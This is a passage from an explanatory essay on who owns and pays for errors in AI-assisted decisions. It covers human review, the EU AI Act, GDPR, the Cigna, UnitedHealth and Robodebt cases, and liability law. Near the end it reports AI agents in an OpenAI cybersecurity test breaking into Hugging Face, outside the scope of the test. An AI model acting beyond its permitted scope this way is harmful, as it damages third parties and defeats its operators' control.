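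The insurer could also hold back part of managers' bonuses for two or three years and pay out less if errors surface. That deals with the delay between savings and complaints, but gives managers a reason not to look for errors.

For ordinary claims, the charge is probably the best of these, because the department that knows the work can choose between more review, a better system and fewer automatic refusals. It works badly for refusals of emergency accommodation, because a manager under pressure could push for a lower estimate of the probability of a disaster. For those decisions, the insurer should fix the review hours and not let departments trade them away.

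### What the EU AI Act requires

An organisation that gets these incentives wrong still has to meet the legal minimum. The EU's AI Act sets one for high-risk systems, including many used in recruitment, credit scoring, public benefits, and risk assessment and pricing for life and health insurance. The Act's list of high-risk uses doesn't mention household insurance claims, so the insurer's system might well not be covered, even in an EU country.

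Article 14 binds providers. They must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseers must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it behaves abnormally
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system at all
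- interrupt the system with a stop button or a similar procedure.

The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". Deployers must also monitor the system, suspend it if they have reason to think it presents a risk, and keep the logs they control for at least six months.

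Neither article sets a minimum time for a review, and the only rule on the number of reviewers is in Article 14, which generally requires two people to confirm a match from a remote biometric identification system before anyone acts on it. Article 26 expressly leaves deployers free to organise their own resources. A regulator could make what seems a strong argument that a reviewer with 20 seconds and no access to the file lacks "necessary support", but the Act doesn't quantify that support. McClune similarly complains that nobody says who the human in the loop is or how to do the job.

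These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices. It did not change the wording on competence and support, as the consolidated text in Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers* shows.

Deployers may find it hard to prove they have complied. *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy and AI governance professionals, observes that teams often point to an organisational chart and assume that is enough. A chart can show a reviewer's name and manager, but not whether she has been trained, can reverse a decision or has time to read the file.

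### Automated decisions under data protection law

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which already applies, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. An organisation may still make such decisions where a contract requires it, a law authorises it or the person explicitly consents. If it relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person obtain human intervention, state their case and contest the decision.

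The word "solely" gives organisations an incentive to add a reviewer in name only. European data protection authorities anticipated this in their 2018 guidelines, which require meaningful oversight by someone with the authority and competence to change the decision. The guidelines don't specify how much time that person needs.

In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on another way to avoid the article. SCHUFA, a German company, calculates scores that predict whether people will repay their debts. A lender refused a woman a loan after seeing her score. SCHUFA argued that it had only supplied a number and that the lender had made the decision. The court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision when the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led to refusal almost every time. The judges were also concerned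 that SCHUFA's interpretation would leave people without protection, because the lender usually could not explain the score and SCHUFA would not have to.

If a deployer nearly always follows a provider's recommendations, the provider may therefore have duties of its own towards the people concerned. It is still unclear how closely the deployer must follow the score for these duties to arise. A low override rate alone would not settle this, because careful reviewers also rarely override a good system.

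The insurer is British, and the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 has rewritten the UK version of Article 22. The Act permits more automated decisions, subject to safeguards such as a right to human intervention, and treats a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement". A 20-second approval would probably not count as meaningful involvement in a disputed burst-pipe claim. The insurer would then have to tell customers about the automated decision and let them contest it with a person who can reconsider it.

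### US rules that a clinician must decide

Some US states are stricter about insurers refusing to pay for care because it is not medically necessary. California allows only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issues, to refuse on that ground. A 2024 amendment, often called the Physicians Make Decisions Act, prohibits AI software from refusing, delaying or changing care on grounds of medical necessity. It requires the clinician to consider the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's medical history and individual circumstances.

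A 2025 Arizona law requires a medical director to review each such refusal individually, use independent medical judgment and not rely solely on anyone else's recommendation. Texas forbids companies that review claims from using an automated system to make an adverse decision, even in part.

These laws set much more detailed requirements for the reviewer than the AI Act does, but they don't set a minimum review time either. California sets a maximum of five business days for an ordinary request and 72 hours for an urgent one. An insurer with too few doctors can meet those deadlines by shortening each review. The state laws also leave out many patients, because ERISA, a federal law on employee benefits, largely prevents states from regulating health plans that employers fund themselves.

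| Rule | Who must comply | What the reviewer must be able to do | Time or staffing |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 14 | Providers of high-risk systems | Understand the output, reverse it and stop the system | Two people for most remote biometric matches, otherwise none |
| AI Act, Article 26 | Deployers of high-risk systems | Oversee the system with competence, training, authority and support | None |
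| GDPR, Article 22 | Organisations that make significant decisions by automated means alone | Reconsider the decision and change it | None |
| California | Health plans and insurers under state regulation | Judge the clinical issues from the patient's own history | A licensed clinician and maximum times for a decision |
| Arizona | Health insurers under state regulation | Review each refusal individually and independently | A medical director, with no minimum time |

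Lawmakers can reasonably avoid setting a minimum review time, because some decisions need far less time than others and reviewers could satisfy a six-minute rule by leaving a file open without reading it. A law could instead require deployers to record how long reviews take and to test what share of errors reviewers catch at that speed, but none of these rules clearly does so.

### Managers who answer in person

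UK financial regulation makes individual senior managers answer for how they run their part of a firm. Under the Senior Managers regime, which has covered insurers since December 2018, each senior manager has a written statement of responsibilities. When a firm breaks a rule in a manager's area, regulators can penalise the manager if they prove that the manager did not take the steps reasonably expected of someone in that position. Managers therefore don't answer for every error. If the head of claims is too junior for the regime to cover, the insurer needs to link each AI system to someone more senior, such as the chief operations officer.

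A case from before the spread of AI agents suggests what regulators expect of managers. In 2018 the bank TSB moved its customers' accounts to a new computer platform, and many customers then could not use them. In 2023 the Prudential Regulation Authority fined the bank's former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620. It found that he had not taken reasonable steps to ensure that TSB supervised its supplier properly, including checking the supplier's assurances that it was ready. A manager who accepts an AI provider's error rates without testing them would be taking a similar risk.

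The FCA's *AI and the future of retail financial services (The Mills Review)* (2026), led by FCA executive director Sheldon Mills, considers how well such rules will work as AI does more. It describes how people move from doing and directing tasks to setting limits and watching results as AI becomes more autonomous. According to A&O Shearman's *Report issued by the Mills Review*, no participating firm asked to change managers' accountability, but many were working out how to keep complying. The Mills Review recommends that the FCA clarify what counts as reasonable steps when AI acts with more autonomy. It also expresses doubt that full autonomy would fit the current framework.

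The review's main argument for personal accountability is that a firm racing to adopt AI may treat fines as a cost of growth, while a manager who could be penalised personally is less likely to. This seems right, but a manager who fears a penalty may respond by collecting signatures and reports that look good in an investigation and do little for customers. The regime also penalises managers only after the firm has broken a rule, and a poor detection rate is not necessarily a breach.

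Advisers have started telling financial firms what to document in response to the review. In *Mills Review*, Grant Thornton expects nearly all senior managers to have some AI duties, which their statements of responsibilities must set out clearly. HSF Kramer says firms should be able to show evidence of reasonable steps and have robust ways to escalate problems. Both firms sell compliance advice, but the insurer could use the same documents to find out who had agreed to shorten reviews.

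In January 2026 Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, which regulates telecoms and media, published a voluntary framework for AI agents. The authority asks organisations to limit what an agent can do, to divide responsibility among the people who approve, build and use it, and to require human approval at chosen points, such as before an irreversible action. It also asks them to check whether that oversight still works. The framework is a better guide to designing a review than the UK regime, but it carries no penalty for organisations that ignore it. An insurer could sensibly use it to decide what might count as reasonable steps in Britain.

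### Bulk sign-off at Cigna

Two US health insurers face lawsuits over the medical review they promised. *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims* (Rucker, Miller and Armstrong, 2023) describes a Cigna process called PxDx, short for procedure-to-diagnosis, which flags claims whose treatment and diagnosis don't match Cigna's list. Company doctors then signed the refusals in batches. "We literally click and submit," a former Cigna doctor told the reporters. According to internal documents, the doctors refused more than 300,000 requests in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. One doctor refused about 60,000 in a month.

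At that speed, 300,000 refusals take 100 hours of doctors' time in all. Six minutes each would take 30,000 hours.

Cigna disputes this account in the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), a court filing that sets out both sides' positions. It calls the 1.2-second figure inaccurate and irrelevant to the legal claims. Cigna says that PxDx speeds up payment for covered care, and that its doctors check the procedure, the diagnosis code and a coverage policy based on medical research before they approve a refusal. It also says that its letters give the reason for a refusal and explain how to appeal, and that its doctors can reverse a refusal when they receive better information.

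This reply is partly reasonable, because a doctor may need very little time to check whether a code appears on a list. But the software has already checked that, so the doctor's signature adds hardly anything. Only the medical record would reveal that the patient's own doctor entered the wrong code or that the patient has an unusual condition, and the former employees told Rucker and colleagues that Cigna's doctors didn't see patient records in this process.

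Pressure to work fast also affected reviewers outside the bulk process, according to *A Doctor at Cigna Said Her Bosses Pressured Her* (2024), by Rucker and Armstrong. Debby Day, who worked at Cigna for nearly 15 years, said the company tracked every minute its doctors spent on cases. She corrected files with the wrong name, body part or disease. One file concerned a newborn who needed an epilepsy evaluation, but a nurse had listed the mother as the patient. Day's correction prevented a probable refusal. She said her managers put her on a performance improvement plan and told her to work faster. If this one former employee's account is accurate, she had the skill and formal authority to catch errors, and her managers penalised her for taking the time to do so.

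In March 2025 a federal judge in California dismissed the plaintiffs' claim against Cigna for unpaid benefits, but allowed claims that the company had breached its duty to plan members and violated California's unfair competition law. Courthouse News' *Judge advances case over Cigna use of algorithms to deny health claims* (2025) reports that he relied on Cigna's own requirement that a doctor evaluate the need for care. The plaintiffs also cite California's clinician rule.

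Two named plaintiffs remain after a third left the case in August 2026 (*Joint Stipulation*, 2026). By then Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents (*Joint Stipulation and Proposed Order to Extend Deadlines*, 2026). In October the plaintiffs asked the court to let them represent a class of 3 million members (Hoff, *Cigna Patients Seek Hefty Class In Cigna Auto Denials Suit*, 2026). Arguments over that request will run until March 2027 under the parties' proposed timetable. The court has not decided whether Cigna broke the law.

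### nH Predict at UnitedHealth

The case against UnitedHealth concerns nH Predict, a tool from its subsidiary naviHealth that estimates how long a patient will need care after leaving hospital by comparing the patient with about six million others. Gene Lokken, aged 91, broke his leg and ankle in 2022. UnitedHealth paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation and then stopped, according to *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands* in HEALTH CARE un-covered, a newsletter critical of insurers. His family paid for nearly a year of care until he died. The family alleges that the company let the tool replace doctors' judgment.

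The "90% error rate" often quoted from the complaint is the share of appealed refusals that were reversed, and the complaint alleges that only about 0.2% of patients appealed. Out of 100,000 refusals, that would mean 200 appeals and 180 reversals, and we wouldn't know whether the other 99,800 refusals were correct. People with strong cases are more likely to appeal, so the true error rate could be far below 90%. Still, a company that reverses nine in ten appealed refusals has good reason to check a random sample of the rest.

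The evidence about staff is stronger, if the court accepts it. InsuranceNewsNet's *Minnesota judge* summarises an investigation by the health news site STAT, which reported that internal documents included a goal of keeping patients' stays within 1% of the days the tool projected. For a 20-day projection, 1% is less than five hours. If the goal applied to an average, staff could still let one patient stay longer, but only by shortening another's stay. Either way, the goal would have discouraged staff from disagreeing with the tool, even though a human still signed the decision.

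UnitedHealth denies that the tool makes coverage decisions. A spokesperson for Optum, the UnitedHealth division that includes naviHealth, told Becker's that the tool is a guide to the care a patient may need, and that coverage follows federal criteria and the terms of the patient's plan. The spokesperson also said the lawsuit has no merit (*Judge denies UnitedHealth's bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case*).

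In 2025 Judge John Tunheim ruled that federal law overrode several of the plaintiffs' state claims, but not those for breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith. UnitedHealth's plan documents stated that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make the decisions. As in the Cigna case, the company's description of its reviews has become one of the main grounds for suing it. An organisation that tells customers "a specialist reviews every claim" may create a duty that no AI law imposes.

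In March 2026, the US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) gave the plaintiffs access to much of what an outsider would need to find out how the company divided savings and responsibility. UnitedHealth had objected that many of the requests were irrelevant or too broad. The court ordered it to produce documents on:

- how the tool works and whether it was meant to replace physicians' decisions
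- the savings UnitedHealth projected for this kind of care
- the pay, performance reviews and discipline of the staff who recommended how long care should last
- how the company's internal AI Review Board oversaw the tool.

The court refused access to the source code and the underlying data. It also left open the central dispute, whether UnitedHealth used the tool to make coverage decisions. It cited a US Senate investigation, which found that the company's refusal rate for care after a hospital stay more than doubled once it began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. An accountable owner should have been able to explain the increase, though more refusals do not necessarily mean more errors.

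Under the timetable in Magistrate Judge Elkins's (2026) *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order*, the plaintiffs have until 31 December 2026 to ask to represent a class, and the case should be ready for trial around 6 December 2027. Since filing suit, the families will by then have waited four years for a trial on whether a person made the decision.

### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme used simple arithmetic rather than AI, but it is the best-documented case of a government removing human checks from decisions about individuals. The Department of Human Services compared the income that people on benefits had reported each fortnight with annual figures from the tax office. Before the scheme, staff investigated discrepancies, for example by asking employers for payroll records, and dealt with about 20,000 cases a year. From 2016 the department largely automated this work, and at the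 scheme's peak it sent about 20,000 notices a week. People had to disprove the alleged debts themselves, sometimes with payslips from years earlier.

If they didn't, the system spread their annual income evenly over the year. Suppose a woman earned A$26,000 in six months of work, then lost her job and truthfully reported no income while on benefits for the other six. The system would calculate her income as A$1,000 every fortnight, including the 13 in which she earned nothing, and issue a demand for repayment.

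A Royal Commission, a public inquiry with the power to compel evidence, reported in July 2023. Commissioner Catherine Holmes called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". The government had claimed about A$1.76 billion from some 433,000 people. Two mothers told the inquiry about sons who had taken their own lives after receiving debt demands.

Many people had known of the problem. In 2014, lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for benefits law, advised that averaging did not fit the legislation. The 2015 Cabinet proposal nevertheless stated that no change in the law was needed. The commission found that Scott Morrison, then social services minister, had allowed the Cabinet to be misled, a finding he rejects. It also found that Kathryn Campbell, who headed the Department of Human Services, did nothing of substance when she received information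 that exposed the illegality.

Warnings also came from staff and from outside the department. Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, wrote to Campbell in 2017 about the errors she was seeing. The same year a tribunal member, Terry Carney, ruled that averaging could not prove a debt, and the department neither appealed nor changed its method. In 2018 an outside law firm gave the Department of Social Services draft advice that the method was unlawful, and officials left it in draft. The government stopped relying on averaging alone in November 2019, when it was about to lose in court.

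Bringing back competent reviewers to check each notice would have helped many people, because the reviewers could have called those people's employers. It would not have helped if the reviewers' job had been to apply the averaging rule correctly. Taylor knew enough to see the fault but had no authority to stop it, and the officials who had the authority didn't use it. Responsibility was also split between two departments, one in charge of the law and the other in charge of the system, so each had some excuse to treat legality as the other's problem.

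The government counted the expected savings in its budget forecasts, while people on benefits bore the consequences of the scheme's errors until the courts intervened. Based on the commission's figures, the scheme appears to have cost the government about A$565 million more than it saved. The commission recommended a legal framework for automated decisions, with a clear way to challenge them, plain explanations and rules that independent experts can examine.

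### A minimum ownership record

In all three cases, investigators or plaintiffs had to reconstruct years later who had decided what. An organisation can write most of it down on one page before it switches a system on. At the insurer, the record might look like this:

| Item | The insurer's entry |
|---|---|
| Owner | The head of claims, by name, with a named deputy, reporting to the chief operations officer |
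| Stop authority | The duty manager can stop any type of decision. A reviewer who finds the same mistake twice can pause that type. Only the head of claims can restart it |
| Review hours | 100 hours a day for the riskiest tenth at six minutes a claim, and 20 hours for calls about emergency accommodation, both rising with the number of claims |
| Escalation path | Reviewer to duty manager within the hour, head of claims the same day, chief risk officer within two days if the fault continues, then the board |
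| Evidence kept | For each claim, the file, the system's version and recommendation, the reviewer's decision and reasons, the time spent, and the name of anyone who overruled the reviewer |

Reviewers should be able to bypass a manager who does nothing by writing directly to the chief risk officer, who must answer in writing. The insurer should also file legal advice, including drafts, with the record, and the owner should sign to confirm having read the advice.

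Ordinary software logs won't supply all the evidence. Piernot and Ana Jankov note in *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?* that companies often log an AI service's inputs and outputs but leave out the model version, the documents it retrieved and the thresholds that shaped the result. Several suppliers may hold these details, so the insurer has to secure access to them in its contracts. Keeping logs for six months, the minimum under the AI Act, would also be too short, because UK customers can generally take a complaint to the Financial Ombudsman Service up to six years after the event.

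The review hours are the entry most likely to go out of date, so risk staff should compare them every month with the hours reviewers worked and the minutes they spent on each claim. If the average review falls below five minutes, the head of claims must add reviewers, send the system fewer claims or sign a new record with the shorter review time and the corresponding detection rate. The record should lapse when the provider changes the model or the owner leaves, and the system should make no new refusals until somebody has signed again.

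## Who pays when an AI system causes harm

A signed record shows who shortened a review, but the family in the damp house will also want to know who will pay their costs for the winter. How much the insurer budgets for oversight depends on who has to pay those costs.

### How liability changes the oversight budget

Suppose the insurer bears only £600 of each £3,000 loss and its customers bear the rest. A review in the riskiest tenth of claims is then worth £5.04 to the insurer instead of £25.20. Each review costs £6, so the insurer skips it. By skipping all 1,000 of these reviews, the insurer gains £960 a day and its customers lose £20,160.

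The reviews become worthwhile for the insurer once it bears about £714 of each loss, or 24%. If it also has to pay bonuses to keep reviewers attentive, at £9.47 a review, the threshold rises to £1,127, or 38%. Making the insurer liable to compensate customers can raise its share of the loss above these thresholds. An insurer that bears only a fifth of the loss breaks even on reviews at an error rate of one in 60, compared with one in 300 if it bears the whole loss.

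The insurer's decision to review depends on how much it expects to pay, which may be much less than it owes. If the law made it liable for the full £3,000 but only one wronged customer in five made a claim, it would expect to pay £600 per error and would skip the reviews again. A court could restore the incentive by awarding each successful claimant five times the loss. This is one economic argument for punitive damages, though English courts rarely award them.

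### The Hand formula and the cheapest way to avoid a loss

The US judge Learned Hand proposed a test for carelessness in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947). A barge broke loose in New York Harbor, struck a tanker and sank with its cargo of flour. The barge's attendant had been away for 21 hours. If he had been aboard, he could have raised the alarm in time for nearby tugs to pump out the water. The court had to decide whether the owner should have kept somebody on the barge, a question much like whether the insurer should have kept a reviewer.

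Hand compared the burden of a precaution, B, with the probability of an accident, P, times the loss it would cause, L. Leaving out the precaution is careless if

B < P·L

He concluded that the owner should have had an attendant aboard during working hours.

A review catches only some errors, so a court should compare its cost with the harm it prevents. This test matches the value-of-review formula if L includes losses to customers. Under it, skipping review is careless for only the riskiest tenth of claims. Courts seldom do this calculation. They usually ask what a competent person in the same trade would have done, though they weigh the same factors in answering.

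The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) for placing a loss on whoever can avoid it most cheaply. Suppose the provider could have found the fault in the update that misreads a clause in 100 claims a day with a £5,000 test before release, and the insurer could have found it with a £20,000 trial on closed claims. The customers could have found it only by each paying a lawyer £500 to read the policy, or £50,000 in total for one day's refusals. The provider should then bear the loss. If the errors come from a 20-second review, the insurer should bear it, because only the insurer can give reviewers more time.

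If a loss falls on the wrong party, the provider and the insurer can correct this by agreement. For instance, the provider can pay the insurer to run the trial. Customers can't take part in that agreement because they don't know there was an update.

### What a claimant must prove

Under strict liability, a person or organisation must compensate for harm even if nobody was careless. Product liability is the main example. The table also includes the non-delegable duty, a duty of protection that an organisation still owes when it hands the work to somebody else.

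| Route | Who pays | What the claimant must prove | How a human reviewer alters the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contract | Whoever broke the agreement | The promise, the breach and the loss | Little, unless the contract promised human review or reasonable conduct |
| Negligence | The careless person or organisation | A duty of care, a failure to take reasonable care, and foreseeable loss as a result | A proper review is evidence of care, and a missing or hurried one is evidence against it |
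| Employer's liability for staff | The employer | An employee did wrong in the course of the job | A careless reviewer makes the employer liable, even if its managers were careful |
| Product liability | The maker, and sometimes the importer or seller | A defect, damage of a kind the law covers, and a link between them | A careless reviewer may share the liability but doesn't remove the defect |
| Non-delegable duty | The organisation that owes the duty | Harm from a failure in the protection it owed | Review may prevent the harm, but a careful organisation can still be liable |

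In July 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce (UKJT), a group backed by the Ministry of Justice, published a statement by Lavy, Munden and colleagues on how these rules apply to unintended harm from AI in England and Wales. They conclude that existing law can deal with most cases. The statement is not law, but Legal IT Insider's *AI liability clarified?* notes that English judges have adopted earlier UKJT statements on other technologies. Whittaker points out in *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?* that very few AI liability cases have reached the courts. He also praises the drafters' confidence in English law, but he advised them, which may have influenced his view.

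Contract law matters most for the insurer's customers. If a policy covers a burst pipe, the insurer owes the money whether or not anyone was careless in refusing the claim. Whether it also owes the family for other losses, such as the cost of living elsewhere, depends partly on its conduct. Under the Insurance Act 2015, an insurer must pay valid claims within a reasonable time, but it is partly protected while it has reasonable grounds for disputing a claim. A reviewer might supply such grounds by reading the plumber's report and the exclusion, but not by spending 20 seconds on the file.

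Someone harmed by an AI system usually has to prove negligence if they have no suitable contract. According to A&O Shearman's *AI liability*, the UKJT considers that professionals are likely to be negligent if they fail to oversee an AI system's outputs or don't check whether a new system suits the task. A professional may also be negligent for not using AI if a competent colleague would have used it. A hospital could therefore face claims for not having a radiologist check an AI system's outputs, or for denying a radiologist software that would have found a patient's tumour.

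The legal test for causation can weaken an insurer's incentive to review claims. Suppose a court decides that the insurer should have reviewed the riskiest tenth of claims. Each customer must ordinarily show that a review would more likely than not have prevented the loss. If reviewers catch 60% of errors, all 14 affected customers a day might succeed, and the insurer would owe them £42,000. If reviewers catch 40%, all 14 might fail, although each £6 review would still have prevented £16.80 of harm. The insurer could then escape liability for skipping reviews because its reviewers were poor. Real cases would depend on how easy the error was to spot, and English courts have sometimes relaxed the test. Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026) explains that the UKJT sees no objection in principle to treating a "material contribution" to the damage as enough where several careless parties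 caused it together. Courts may also draw inferences against a defendant that failed to keep the relevant records.

An employer is liable for wrongs its staff commit, but not in the same way for errors its software makes, because software is not a legal person. Suppose an insurer's software wrongly refuses a customer, and Ruth, an employee with six minutes to review the decision and a clear warning, carelessly approves it. If she owes the customer a duty of care, the insurer is liable for her mistake. If there were no reviewer, the customer would have to show that the insurer itself was careless in leaving the decision to software. If the reviewer were Daniel, who had only 20 seconds, the claim would again be about how the insurer set up the work.

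Some organisations can be liable even if they took every reasonable step. The UKJT gives the example of an NHS trust that uses another company's diagnostic tool. If the tool harms a patient, the trust could have to compensate the patient, and would then have to recover the money from the tool's developer.

Human review can also increase a company's legal risk. In defamation law, a company that manually checks an AI system's output before publishing it is more likely to count as the publisher. But Whittaker adds that several defences are unavailable for statements generated entirely by AI without human review. A company that removes its editors may therefore find it harder to defend itself against a defamation claim.

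### Software as a product in Britain and the EU

Strict product liability in Britain comes from the Consumer Protection Act 1987, which generally covers AI only inside a physical product. The Act covers a faulty robot but probably not an insurer's claims software. Otherwise, there is generally no liability without fault, according to SCL's summary in *UKJT says English law already has the tools to address AI harms* (2026).

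The Law Commission, which recommends legal reforms to the UK government, proposed in October 2026 to treat AI systems as products. Mondaq's *Will Great Britain Follow The EU With Reform Of Product Liability Law?* (2026) describes a proposal that, when a defect is exceptionally hard to prove, the defendant would have to either accept that the product was defective, with damages starting at 50%, or try to disprove it. The consultation closes on 14 January 2027, and Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A “Product”* (2026) expects a final report in late 2027.

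The EU's new Product Liability Directive makes providers of AI systems liable for defects without proof of fault, including defects caused by updates or by a lack of safety updates. Freeman, Oberschelp de Meneses and colleagues (2025), in *EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules*, explain how the directive also eases the burden of proof. A court may presume a defect after an obvious malfunction. If technical complexity makes a claim excessively difficult to prove, the claimant may need to show only that a defect or a causal link is likely. Courts can also order companies to disclose evidence.

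The directive covers products that companies place on the market or put into service from 9 December 2026, but claimants depend on each member state to write it into national law. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reported in late summer that Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had done so and that twelve states had drafts. Germany published its law on 27 October. The law will let German courts order disclosure from suppliers and software companies that are not parties to the case, according to A&O Shearman's *New Product Liability Act Promulgated* (2026). Januschewsky's *Neue Produkthaftung* (2026) found that the Austrian parliament still had no government bill five days before the deadline.

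National laws will also differ on errors that nobody could have discovered. In Germany, a maker can defend itself by proving that the defect could not have been found with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. Finland's draft has no such defence. In the small responsibility gap that remains after careful testing, a victim may therefore get compensation in Finland but not in Germany, although nobody deserves blame.

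The directive would do little for most of the insurer's customers, even in the EU. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) notes that the directive covers harm to people but not lost money, and a wrongly refused £3,000 claim is mainly lost money. It covers some damage to private property and data, but companies cannot claim under it. It also puts the loss on the provider, and an insurer that uses the system counts as the provider only if it changes the system substantially or sells it under its own name. The directive therefore gives providers much more reason to test their software than it gives deployers to pay for reviewers.

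A second proposal, the AI Liability Directive, would have made it easier to sue for carelessness with AI, including suing deployers in some cases. The European Commission proposed it in 2022 and withdrew it in 2025. In *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, Stanciuc (2026) reports that in October 2026 Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for new liability rules, and the centre-right replied that the AI Act is enough.

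Italy has adopted similar tools in a decree in force since 30 September 2026, which Mondaq's *Italy's Evolving AI Framework* describes. A court can order a company to hand over its logs and information on its human oversight. If the claimant proves that the company breached the AI Act, the court presumes that the breach caused the harm unless the company proves otherwise. Since the Act's duties for listed high-risk systems don't apply until December 2027, the presumption will do little to enforce human oversight before then.

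### What three cases add

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a customer asked the airline's website chatbot about reduced fares after his grandmother died. The answer wrongly indicated that he could buy a ticket and claim the discount afterwards. Air Canada argued that it was not responsible for the chatbot's information. A Canadian tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, and rejected the argument. It found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the answers accurate and ordered it to pay about C$812, which the airline said it would do. Few customers will sue over sums this small, so a company could lose every such case and still save money by leaving its chatbot unchecked.

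*Mobley v. Workday* tests whether a provider can be liable for decisions made with its software. Derek Mobley alleges that Workday's screening tools discriminated against him because of his race, age and disability when he applied for more than 100 jobs. Workday replied that employers make the hiring decisions. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin allowed Mobley to argue that Workday acted as the employers' agent, because they had allegedly handed it the task of rejecting applicants. One rejection arrived at 1:50 in the morning, less than an hour after he applied. In May 2025 she let the age claim proceed on behalf of other applicants aged 40 or over, without deciding whether the tools discriminated. Workday's argument would be much stronger if recruiters judged each application than if their review was nominal.

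*Benavides v. Tesla* shows how a jury can divide a loss between a maker and the person supervising its system. In 2019, a driver in Key Largo, Florida, was using Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, when he bent down to look for his phone. His car went through an intersection at about 62 mph and hit a parked vehicle, killing Naibel Benavides and badly injuring her boyfriend. According to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026), jurors found Tesla 33% responsible and ordered it to pay $42.6 million as its share of the compensation, plus $200 million in punitive damages.

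If Tesla expected to pay for only a third of the harm from such crashes, it would have much less reason to prevent them. The punitive damages reversed that effect by raising Tesla's bill to well over the roughly $129 million the jury assigned to the victims' losses.

The trial judge upheld the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court. In November it asked the court to set the verdict aside, arguing that the driver's recklessness, not a defect in the car, caused the crash (Curley (2026), *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*). A manufacturers' association supports Tesla, arguing that the verdict punishes carmakers for failing to prevent reckless driving (Kang (2026), *Biz Group Urges 11th Circ. To Toss $243M Tesla Crash Verdict*). That argument is weaker if a maker can foresee that drivers will stop watching, as Uber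 could before the death in Tempe.

### Agents that nobody was directing

Since 1 January 2026, California's Assembly Bill 316 (AB 316) has barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that it "autonomously caused the harm". The law still allows evidence about causation, foreseeability and other people's fault, as the full text in FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code* shows. A claimant therefore still has to prove the rest of the case.

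The UKJT takes a similar position for England. Freshfields' *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms* (2026) quotes its view that a developer or deployer is "highly likely" to be liable for an AI system's autonomous acts, unless acts of that kind were unforeseeable. Much depends on what the system can do and how closely people supervised it, or should have. Suppose the insurer gives an agent access to its policy database and tells it to clear a backlog, and the agent cancels 200 valid policies. The insurer didn't ask for this, but wrongful cancellations are an obvious risk of letting an agent cancel policies.

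An incident in July 2026 was harder to foresee in detail. AI agents that OpenAI was running in a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and four days later OpenAI found that its agents had probably carried it out. In August OpenAI published a technical report, and the research organisation METR published an independent investigation, which found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack.

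OpenAI acknowledged its agents' part in the attack, which is different from accepting legal liability for Hugging Face's losses. Axios reported in September that the US senator Josh Hawley had opened an inquiry into the breach. According to Stanciuc, the European Commission is investigating both OpenAI and Anthropic over hacks by their agents. These inquiries could lead to penalties or new rules, but they don't by themselves compensate anyone.

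The fact that nobody directed the agents at Hugging Face would do little to help OpenAI against a claim for compensation. OpenAI was testing how well the agents could break into computer systems, so an attack outside the test was a foreseeable kind of accident, even if nobody could have predicted the target. A court would then ask whether OpenAI had taken reasonable precautions. Applying the Hand formula would mean comparing the cost of stronger barriers and closer monitoring with the harm they would probably have prevented to all the companies the agents could have reached.

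If that claim failed, the EU's new directive would not help Hugging Face. Companies cannot claim under it, and agents in a developer's own tests may not count as products on the market. Kim van Sparrentak, a Green member of the European Parliament, wants a liability law that covers the testing and development of AI. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has also suggested a liability framework for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks by themselves. OpenAI would be subject to this framework, which could increase or limit what the company has to pay, depending on the details.

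The law is more lenient on developers when someone deliberately misuses their AI systems. The UKJT compares the developer of a general-purpose model to a knife manufacturer, who is not normally liable for a stabbing. A&O Shearman doubts that the comparison holds for models whose misuse could do far more widespread damage. The comparison also fits the Hugging Face attack badly, because no criminal used the model to cause the harm.

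### Indemnities and insurance

After a court decides who owes the victim money, a contract may shift that cost to someone else through an indemnity, which is a promise to cover another party's losses. Suppose the law makes the insurer pay customers the full £3,000 for each error, but the provider agrees to reimburse 80%. The insurer again bears only £600 and has no financial reason to review the riskiest claims. The provider would now save £20.16 from each review, so it should require reviews as a condition of the indemnity or pay for them itself.

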